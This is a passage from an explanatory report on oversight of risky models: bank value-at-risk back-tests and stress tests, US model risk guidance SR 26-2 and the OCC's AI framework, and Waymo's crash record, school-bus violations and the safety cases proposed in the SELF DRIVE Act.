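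The detection delay depends largely on the size of the error. The fifth loss above the estimate arrives after 5/*p* trading days on average, which is 250 days, or about a year, for the model with *p* at 0.02. If *p* were 0.10, the average wait would be only 50 trading days, or about ten weeks.

The back-test also ignores the size of each loss. If two banks both estimated $10 million, and one lost $11 million on each of four days while the other lost $500 million on each of four days, both would be in the green zone. The Basel Committee later replaced value at risk in its capital formula with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent of cases, but kept a count of days for the back-test.

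### Back-tests in 2007 and 2008

In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before the Financial Crisis* (2014), Federal Reserve economists James O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń compared large banks' daily trading results with the banks' value-at-risk (VaR) estimates. Before the crisis, the estimates were very conservative, and losses exceeded them less often than expected. During the crisis, losses exceeded them far too often, and these losses came in clusters.

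Deutsche Bank, for example, counted 35 days in 2008 on which losses would have exceeded its estimate, and 12 in 2007, according to its 2008 annual report. The expected number was two or three a year. Both counts fall in the red zone. A correct model has less than one chance in 10,000 of producing 12 such days in a year.

The back-test therefore showed that the model was wrong, and the count for 2007 came before the worst losses of 2008. Nobody had to foresee a collapse in the mortgage market. But moving from the green zone to the red raises the multiplier only from three to four, so the capital requirement grows by a third. The increase also comes after the bank has started losing money, when new capital is hardest to find.

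An increase of a third does little if the estimate omits most of the risk. The *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (2008) explains how the Swiss bank lost $18.7 billion in 2007 on investments tied to US home loans. Many had the top credit rating, AAA, and staff calculated their value at risk from five years of prices for AAA products. Those prices had barely moved, so even holdings with no protection against a fall added little to the bank's value at risk.

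A back-test in 2006 could not have exposed this mistake, because the prices were still barely moving, but a reviewer could have by asking why investments that depended on house prices should behave like everything else with an AAA rating. The RAF's Nimrod teams had reasoned similarly when they took 30 years of flying as proof that the aircraft was safe.

O'Brien and Szerszeń also tested simple statistical models that respond quickly when markets become more volatile. During the crisis, losses exceeded these models' estimates on fewer days than they exceeded the banks' own, and those days did not cluster. The banks' models therefore failed partly because they were slow to use recent results. A faster model would still not have detected a danger that had not yet affected any price.

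### From a scenario to a capital requirement

A stress test starts with a bad event, which need not have happened before, and estimates what a bank would lose. In early 2009 investors did not know which large US banks could survive a deeper recession. The Federal Reserve and other supervisors tested the 19 largest bank holding companies, and the Federal Reserve published the results that May in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*. The exercise had five steps:

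1. Supervisors wrote the scenarios. In the harsher one, the economy shrank by 3.3 per cent in 2009, house prices fell by 22 per cent that year, and unemployment averaged 10.3 per cent in 2010.
2. Each bank estimated its losses over the two years for each type of loan. Supervisors checked the estimates against their own ranges, such as 18 to 20 per cent for credit cards.
3. Each bank estimated how much income it would have to absorb those losses, and supervisors checked that too.
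4. Supervisors worked out how much capital each bank would have left at the end of 2010. They compared it with targets, one of which was common equity worth 4 per cent of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more.
5. A bank that fell short had to raise the difference.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $7 billion of common equity. If it would lose $9 billion and earn $5 billion in the scenario, it would end with $3 billion of common equity, or 3 per cent of risk-weighted assets. It would have to raise another $1 billion now, before any of the losses had happened.

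The supervisors estimated losses of about $600 billion across the 19 companies in the harsher scenario. Ten of the companies needed more capital, a total of $185 billion measured from the end of 2008. They had already covered much of this through earnings, asset sales and other steps, and had six months to raise the remaining $75 billion.

It is hard to judge how accurate the exercise was, though economists often treat it as a success. Unemployment averaged 9.3 per cent in 2009, above the 8.9 per cent supervisors had assumed for that year in the harsher scenario, but house prices fell much less than they had assumed. The US Treasury had also promised capital to any of the companies that could not raise it privately, so their survival is weak evidence that the loss estimates were right.

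### The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

The US government had already run a stress test for years on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two of the largest financial companies in the world. They buy home loans from lenders and guarantee investors against default. In 1992 Congress ordered a new regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to set their capital requirements with a stress test, and OFHEO began enforcing the test in 2002.

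Under a stress test run by their regulator, OFHEO, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac each had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage defaults and large changes in interest rates, plus another 30 per cent for other risks. OFHEO based its standard for severe defaults on a 1980s slump in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma. The test still showed that both companies had enough capital shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008. Taxpayers eventually put in about $187 billion.

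*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (W. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, 2015) found two main faults in the test. OFHEO never updated the model's specification or parameters while the rule was in force, and it assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Each fault led the test to underestimate losses, and therefore the capital the companies needed.

The parameters are the numbers that turn a scenario into a forecast of defaults. Suppose that 2 per cent of borrowers with older loans defaulted when house prices fell by a tenth. Lenders then relax their standards, so that 5 per cent of newer borrowers would default after the same fall. If the companies guarantee $1 trillion of the newer loans and lose 40 per cent of the value of each loan that defaults, the old parameter gives losses of $8 billion and the new one $20 billion. An analyst who enters the latest list of loans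 every quarter but keeps the old parameter will still get the lower figure.

OFHEO ran its test every quarter, but this did not amount to continuous assurance because nobody updated the assumptions that linked the loans to the losses. One obstacle to updating them was that OFHEO had written the model into a published regulation, which it could change only through formal rule-making. Publication let outsiders check the formula, but it also let the companies see which risks the formula underestimated.

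The mild scenario is easier to excuse than the old parameters, because Frame, Gerardi and Willen knew how far house prices had fallen and OFHEO did not. Updating the parameters did not require predicting the crisis, because OFHEO could have compared the defaults its model forecast with those that occurred. As with the Nimrod's fuel leaks, a check made in advance needed outcome data to keep it accurate.

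### Four ways to examine a credit-scoring model

US regulators tried to apply that lesson to their supervision of models in general. According to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, banks before 2008 relied on complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in a crisis, and too few independent people challenged the models. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017.

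On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The agencies define a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates, which excludes a simple spreadsheet sum. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions that rely on a model's output. A sound model can still carry high risk if people use it for the wrong purpose.

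SR 26-2 keeps the principle of effective challenge from the older guidance, along with three components of validation: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate the chance that a personal loan applicant will default within a year. Its developers fit the model to 200,000 past loans, and the bank plans to lend to anyone whose estimated chance of default is below 5 per cent.

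To assess conceptual soundness, a validator examines the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran. Here the validator notices that all 200,000 loans date from years of low unemployment. The model may rank applicants well and still underestimate how many will default in a recession. The validator can check this before launch by running the model on loans from 2007 to 2009. When the theory behind a complex model is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest measuring how interpretable the model is or comparing it with other models.

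Outcomes analysis, which includes back-testing, compares the model's estimates with what happened. Suppose the bank lends to 10,000 people whose estimated chance of default is 3 per cent. It should expect about 300 defaults, and if borrowers default independently, the total would typically vary by about 17. After a year the bank counts 390, far more than chance would explain if defaults were independent. But many borrowers can lose their jobs at once in a recession, so the validator still has to find out whether the model or the economy is responsible. The bank has also waited a year for the result, and it will never learn how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

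Ongoing monitoring can give an earlier warning by checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. Three months after launch, the bank's staff notice that the share of applicants using a new phone app has risen from 5 to 40 per cent. Hardly any of these borrowers have had time to default, but the data used to develop the model included few people like them. The rising share is a leading indicator that the bank can act on before losses occur.

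The agencies define effective challenge as critical analysis by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. Suppose the validator recommends a limit of $2,000 on loans through the app until the bank has a year of results. If the head of lending can ignore this good advice because the app is bringing in business, the validator lacks the standing that effective challenge requires. BP's auditors at Texas City also lacked this standing, while QinetiQ's staff were independent but did not read the Nimrod reports.

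Banks generally validate a model before using it. SR 26-2 allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, and suggests that the bank then limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. Banks that buy a model may not receive its code or the data behind it, but the agencies still advise them to learn how the model works and to compare its estimates with outcomes. That comparison matters more when the bank can see less of the model's design.

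The agencies also want banks to consider the combined risk from all their models. If the credit-scoring model and two others all depend on unemployment staying below 6 per cent, they can fail together even though each passed its own validation.

### Guidance that banks need not follow

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its credit-scoring model therefore cannot criticise the bank just for departing from the guidance. The examiner would have to show that the omission broke a law or led to an unsafe or unsound practice.

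The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the main changes from 2011:

| Subject | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | Assets of $1 billion or more | Assets above $30 billion |
| Basis of effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing |
| Independence of validators | Detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |
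| Back-tests of value at risk | Detailed discussion | No detailed discussion |
| Early-warning metrics | Detailed discussion | No detailed discussion |

The agencies' reasons for changing the guidance were its cost and its uneven fit across banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) cites supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and notes that practices suited to one bank may not suit another. According to Orrick, banks and OCC officials had indicated that the old guidance was being applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small community banks. The OCC also withdrew its separate 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

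There is a good argument for flexibility. A yearly validation that a bank performs only because examiners expect it can become the kind of ritual that Michael Power described in auditing. A small bank with one simple model may learn more from tracking its loan defaults than from a consultant's report.

The reduced emphasis on independence is harder to defend. Rigour matters more than reporting lines, as the agencies say, but reviewers have less reason to be rigorous when they report to the person whose model they are judging. The loss of detail on early-warning metrics is also unfortunate, because these metrics are the part of model monitoring most likely to help banks detect problems sooner. Many banks will probably keep using them, but those that want to save money now have less reason to do so.

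### Why the agencies left out generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 still covers traditional statistical models and simpler kinds of AI, so it applies to a machine-learning model that a bank uses to score loan applicants. It excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text or computer code, and agentic AI, which can take actions towards a goal. A footnote says they are excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the guidance, banks should use their general risk management to decide what controls these systems need.

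Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a fuller explanation in her speech *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies may require a different approach. She wanted other risk-management practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI in ways that encourage innovation.

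The American Banker article agrees that SR 11-7 suited statistical models that give the same answer each time, and that applying it strictly to large language models had created uncertainty that slowed careful projects. But it objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its AI agents and who challenges them, but the bank has no agreed standard for judging its answer.

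The gap matters most where several agents work together. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner, an independent validator and limits on its performance. For example, one agent might read an applicant's payslips, a second estimate the risk of default and a third set the size of the loan. If the first reads a monthly salary as a weekly one, the bank will lend far too much even if the other two work perfectly. Validating each agent separately could miss this, because the danger comes from the connection between them, as it did in the Nimrod's fuel and hot-air systems.

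Other critics argue that banks and examiners should not wait for new guidance. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have an obligation to face the risks, even if rapid progress makes definitive guidance impractical. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, suggests that examiners already have some of the tools they need. State attorneys general go further and want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

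The novelty that the agencies cite is a poor reason to exclude a technology from broad principles. Effective challenge does not depend on how a system works, and monitoring becomes more important when the system changes often. Rapid change is, however, a good reason not to fix detailed tests in guidance, since OFHEO's experience shows what can happen when a regulator writes a model into a rule and does not update it.

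### Whether the agencies have asked for comment

In April 2026 the OCC said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis dated 9 July, still described the request as planned. In September the agencies asked for comment on the related subject of how banks manage risks from outside suppliers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). As of early December, they do not appear to have published the request on AI.

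Examiners are already looking at how banks use AI. Some work full-time inside the largest banks, and Anthropic has compared its own use of outside assessors to this arrangement. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI models, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

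The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November, when it issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI (OCC 2026). It says the framework is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 already covers the others. It expects to update the framework regularly as the technology and its uses change.

Under the framework, examiners can judge a system by what would happen if it failed, how much authority it has and how closely people supervise it. These factors matter more than its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By the same reasoning, an agent that approves loans would need stronger controls than one that summarises applications for a loan officer.

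*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a framework in which a bank may assess each use of AI before deployment and again after a material change. The bank's monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, which addresses the weakness of a back-test that only counts bad days. Some principles of model risk management may still be useful, although banks may need to adapt them to systems that give different answers to the same question or that suppliers update continuously.

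According to Morrison Foerster, the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. A bank that lets an AI agent approve loans without first testing it would not breach the framework, but the OCC's examiners now have a list of questions to ask about the agent.

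## Driverless taxis: crash records, near misses and safety cases

Drivers in the United States travel about 92 million miles for each person killed on the roads, so a driverless taxi company can go a long time without a death even if its cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Less serious crashes happen much more often, so a crash record that is weak evidence about deaths can still be strong evidence about injuries.

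Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes the most detailed record. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2025) that it does not approve vehicles or new technologies in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet its standards, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards.

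### How many safe miles are enough

Suppose a fleet of cars causes deaths at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *N* miles without a death is approximately:

P(no deaths in *N* miles) = e^(−*rN*)

A high rate makes a long clean record unlikely. Statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would give the clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which e^(−*rN*) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *rN* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is:

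*r* = 3/*N*

After 30 million miles without a death, the fleet's true rate could still be as high as one death every 10 million miles, about nine times the rate for human drivers.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this kind of calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

*N* = 3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

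A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Covering that distance without a death would show only that the cars are probably no deadlier than human drivers. If one person died along the way, the cars would have to cover about 435 million miles to show the same thing. Showing that they cause at most half as many deaths per mile as human drivers would take 550 million miles without a death.

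It takes much less driving to measure how often a fleet causes more frequent harms. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a crash that seriously injures or kills someone about once every 5 million miles. About 14 million miles without such a crash would be enough to show that a fleet does at least as well.

### Waymo's record on injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

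| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages that the company publishes. The results have been stable. Three months earlier, based on just over 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

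The comparison has four main steps:

1. Waymo counts the crashes it reported to NHTSA under a federal order, whoever was at fault. The order covers every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag.
2. It calculates human crash rates from police reports and mileage figures for the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts usually have more crashes per mile.
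4. It raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people do not report about 32 per cent of them to the police.

The last step makes an adjustment based on a national estimate, which may not fit every city. Without this adjustment, Waymo would have 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers instead of 82 per cent. The company does not apply the adjustment to its figure for serious injuries.

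Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly answers this. It found that Waymo's cars had 90 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of several companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes. Of the remaining 736, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 per cent to the police, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these police-reportable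 crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

The institute's results varied more between cities than Waymo's did. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study is not wholly independent of Waymo, because it uses the company's mileage data. The researchers could not calculate crash rates for other companies, because no rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive and only Waymo does so voluntarily. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

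These analyses establish that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets in the cities studied. Three serious crashes where 58 would be expected is too large a gap to be due to chance. Even if Waymo's estimate of the human rate were twice the true figure, its cars would still have had about 90 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

### Deaths, freeways and new software

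The record does not show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo, the upper bound on Waymo's death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate. Waymo acknowledges having too few miles for a statistical comparison, and it does not report deaths separately. Its low rate of serious injuries is still a good reason to expect fewer deaths, because serious and fatal crashes have many of the same causes, whereas the falls that BP counted at Texas City had little to do with explosions.

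Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little, and includes no cities that get much snow. The freeway gap matters because Waymo has since recalled its software for a fault that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, the company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

The 3/*N* rule also assumes that the rate stays the same over all *N* miles, but each new software release can change it. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because splitting them by release would leave too few crashes in each to analyse.

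In mid-2026 its cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, so a release used for six weeks would cover 24 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on that release's death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate. The company would have to keep the same release for 69 weeks to reach the 275 million miles needed to compare death rates, but less than four weeks to reach the 14 million needed for serious injuries. Crash records can therefore show quite quickly whether a new release seriously injures people more often than human drivers do, but the company will probably replace the release long before it has driven enough miles to compare deaths.

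Miles driven with earlier software are still some evidence of how safe a new release will be. If many releases in a row have had low crash rates, the company's development and testing methods are probably sound, and the next release will probably be safe too. How useful those miles are as evidence about a particular hazard depends on what the engineers changed. A new map of Phoenix barely affects the evidence about cyclists in Los Angeles, but a change in how the car predicts other road users' behaviour, like the one Waymo made in August 2025, could affect any situation in which the car has to give way.

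### The school buses in Austin

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. On a two-lane road without a median, every state requires drivers in both directions to stop (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

Waymo had also designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could then classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car could drive on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Its cars had passed 100 million miles in July, so the first 100 million miles could not have revealed this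 fault.

On 22 September a Waymo slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then passed it. The company's own monitoring recorded the event, and engineers later identified it as the first known case. In October they found the cause while investigating a rise in such events.

Outsiders found the problem separately. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after the media reported that a Waymo had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta. In *Investigation PE25013*, NHTSA said earlier incidents were very likely because the cars were driving about 2 million miles a week. The Atlanta case also led Austin's school district to review video from its bus cameras. An assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that the district's bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymos. The cameras had filmed Waymos illegally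 passing buses since the first week of classes in August.

The August release may not explain all of these violations, because Atlanta's schools told Blad that they had recorded violations since May. If that date is right, the cars had another weakness around school buses that fixing the August fault would not have removed.

On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a correction without waiting for its next regular release. It updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and on 5 November it assured the school district, Austin ISD, that software updates were in place. The district replied that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five had happened after Waymo's assurance, although some of those cars may not yet have received the update. In one, a Waymo drove past a school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while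 the student was still in the road.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating when students use the buses. On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office, Tanya Topka, asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend the service, according to the safety engineer Phil Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. It did file a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The cars needed no further work because Waymo had already updated the software.

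Cameras filmed another violation the next day. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists others on 13 and 19 December and 12 January. By mid-January the district's total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

In November 2026, a year after the update, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether it had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but police can issue a citation only if a camera records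 the violation or a witness sees it.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, began its own investigation in January. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the 12 January violation in detail.

At about 7.55 a.m. a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to one of Waymo's remote advisers, in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The adviser answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no collisions. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

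The recall described a car that wrongly decided to move out of a bus's way. On 12 January, the car stopped and sent the right query to a person, who answered it incorrectly, so correcting the August fault would not have prevented that error.

Waymo says an independent audit found its remote assistance programme in line with the industry's best practices. An auditor can confirm that a company trains and supervises its agents well without learning how often they misread a picture of a bus. The company could measure this by showing agents recorded scenes and counting their mistakes. Stopping unnecessarily delays the car by perhaps a minute, but wrongly passing a school bus could kill a child, so the car could wait for a second agent to agree before it passes a possible school bus.

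### Twenty violations without an injury

None of the known violations in Austin led to a collision, so none of them added to Waymo's injury figures. Suppose that one violation in 1,000 injures a child, a figure assumed here only for illustration. The chance that 20 violations cause no injury is then:

0.999^20 ≈ 0.98

An audit that counted injuries would therefore have found none 98 per cent of the time. At 1.5 violations a week, it would have taken almost nine years to reach an even chance of an injury in Austin. Twenty harmless violations are also weak evidence that the behaviour is safe, because by the 3/*N* rule they show only that fewer than about 15 per cent of violations injure someone.

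The violations were a useful leading indicator, available within weeks, because a car that passes a stopped school bus can easily hit a child. But detection varied by city. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry automatic cameras, while Atlanta relied on people who happened to see a violation. A city with neither cameras nor witnesses would also have had a clean record for violations.

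It is still disputed whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, said he was confident they were better. Koopman's rough estimate is that they commit perhaps ten times as many violations as human drivers, who commit an estimated 42 million a year nationwide. A fair comparison would need both groups' violations per encounter with a stopped bus, but Waymo has given only a general figure of thousands of encounters a week.

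Both the company's injury figures and Koopman's estimate could be right. A car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still be worse at one uncommon task, because that task has little effect on the average. The overall record strongly supports keeping the cars on the road, but it does little to justify running them near school buses while a known fault remains. Waymo could have suspended the service in Austin for a few hours on school days and kept most of the benefit.

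Crash counts did include a different event involving a child. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a girl who ran into the street from behind a double-parked car near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her, and estimated from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. NHTSA opened an investigation into that collision as well.

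### What a vehicle safety case contains

Waymo says it tests every new software release against acceptance criteria before using it on the road, and that its safety case explains why it considers the system safe enough. If so, the August release passed these checks despite containing the fault. Koopman asks how the checks missed the fault if it was new, and why Waymo had not dealt with it sooner if it was old.

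UL 4600, a voluntary standard that Koopman helped to write, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. The American safety organisation UL first published it in 2020. It lists many topics that the company must consider, such as weather, pedestrians, failed sensors, machine learning, maintenance and the people who assist the car. Assessors independent of the developers then examine the case. The standard sets no minimum number of test miles or maximum crash rate.

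UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that can show when a claim in the case has stopped being true. Part of a case about school buses might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence before release | Indicator during use |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a school bus with its stop arm out | Tests with different buses, in rain and at dusk | Buses the car missed, found by reviewing recordings |
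| The car stays stopped until the arm goes back in | Simulations and track tests, repeated for every release | Early departures per 1,000 stops |
| Remote agents correctly identify school buses | Tests with recorded scenes | Wrong answers found by a second reviewer |

The event of 22 September would have been evidence against the second claim, and the agent's wrong answer on 12 January would have been evidence against the third. If the company had written only the first two rows, its safety case could have been correct about the software but omitted the danger from a human mistake.

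The tests would also have to cover how features interact, which was the problem with the Nimrod's fuel and hot-air systems. A car could pass separate tests of staying out of a bus's way and waiting for children, and still make the wrong choice in front of a real bus. The Nimrod's safety case also contained false claims, so a safety case for the cars would help only if someone checked its claims against what the cars do.

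### What the SELF DRIVE Act would require

Congress is considering whether to make safety cases compulsory. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* on 5 February. The bill would bar manufacturers from selling an automated driving system or putting one into interstate commerce without a safety case to support the conclusion that the system does not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury.

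The case would describe the car's hardware and software, the conditions in which it can drive, the company's hazard analyses, and the criteria the company used to judge the results. It would also explain how the car responds to school buses and complies with traffic law. By 30 September 2027, NHTSA would have to issue a standard that requires a case for each version of a driving system. The bill's definitions do not include "version", so it is unclear whether a software release like the one of August 2025 would need a new case. If not, a company could rely on a case written for software that its cars no longer use.

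The bill would require companies to report their mileage every quarter for five years, which would fill the gap that IIHS found in the mileage data. They would also have to report crashes in which someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed, or the vehicle hits someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. None of the known school-bus violations in Austin met any of these conditions, so the new database would not have included them.

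Representative Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, offered a replacement text dated 8 February. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) lists several things that a safety case "may include", such as the company's system for managing safety, its procedure for checking software changes before release, and its methods for monitoring cars in use and investigating near misses. A company could leave all of these out, although they are the parts of a safety case most likely to have helped in Austin, where the known fault arrived with a software change and first appeared as near misses.

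### The objection that nobody has to read the case

Michael Brooks, director of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to an earlier draft in January. In *Center for Auto Safety testimony for Energy and Commerce* (Brooks, 2026), he pointed out that manufacturers would keep their safety cases and not have to submit them to the government. He compared a safety case to a quiz that companies "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". He also criticised the draft for limiting reports to crashes, when other incidents could help regulators prevent a tragedy.

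The bill would make this weakness more serious because it would stop states from banning a driving system whose manufacturer has developed a safety case, even if no official has read it. The version introduced in February does protect state traffic laws, insurance rules and the right to sue under common law. Brooks had feared the draft would weaken some of these.

The bill would require manufacturers to hand over a safety case when NHTSA asks for it. One practical argument for requiring it only on request is that the agency might not have enough qualified staff to read a long document from every company for every software version. But officials need a reason to ask. NHTSA began its school-bus investigation after media reports, when the faulty software had already been in wide use for about a month.

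A compromise would be to require companies to file a short list of their main safety claims and indicators, and to tell NHTSA when an indicator shows that a claim has failed. In Austin, this could have alerted the agency in September. It would still depend on companies choosing good indicators and reporting them honestly.

A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew her co-sponsorship and voted against it, although she expected the parties to agree eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). By mid-June the full Energy and Commerce Committee had not reached a bipartisan agreement (Peters, Fischer and Little, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). Its leaders hoped to add the bill to a larger transport package. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have passed it.

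A separate proposal for driverless trucks has had more support. On 22 May the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 for a bill that would require manufacturers to show, in a safety case, that a driverless truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. The Trump administration is also working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such a rule could apply to a car that passes a stopped school bus, whether or not it hits anyone.

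## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Many employers use software to score, rank or reject job applicants. The software produces results every working day, but each applicant sees only their own, so a woman it rejects cannot tell whether it rejects women more often than men.

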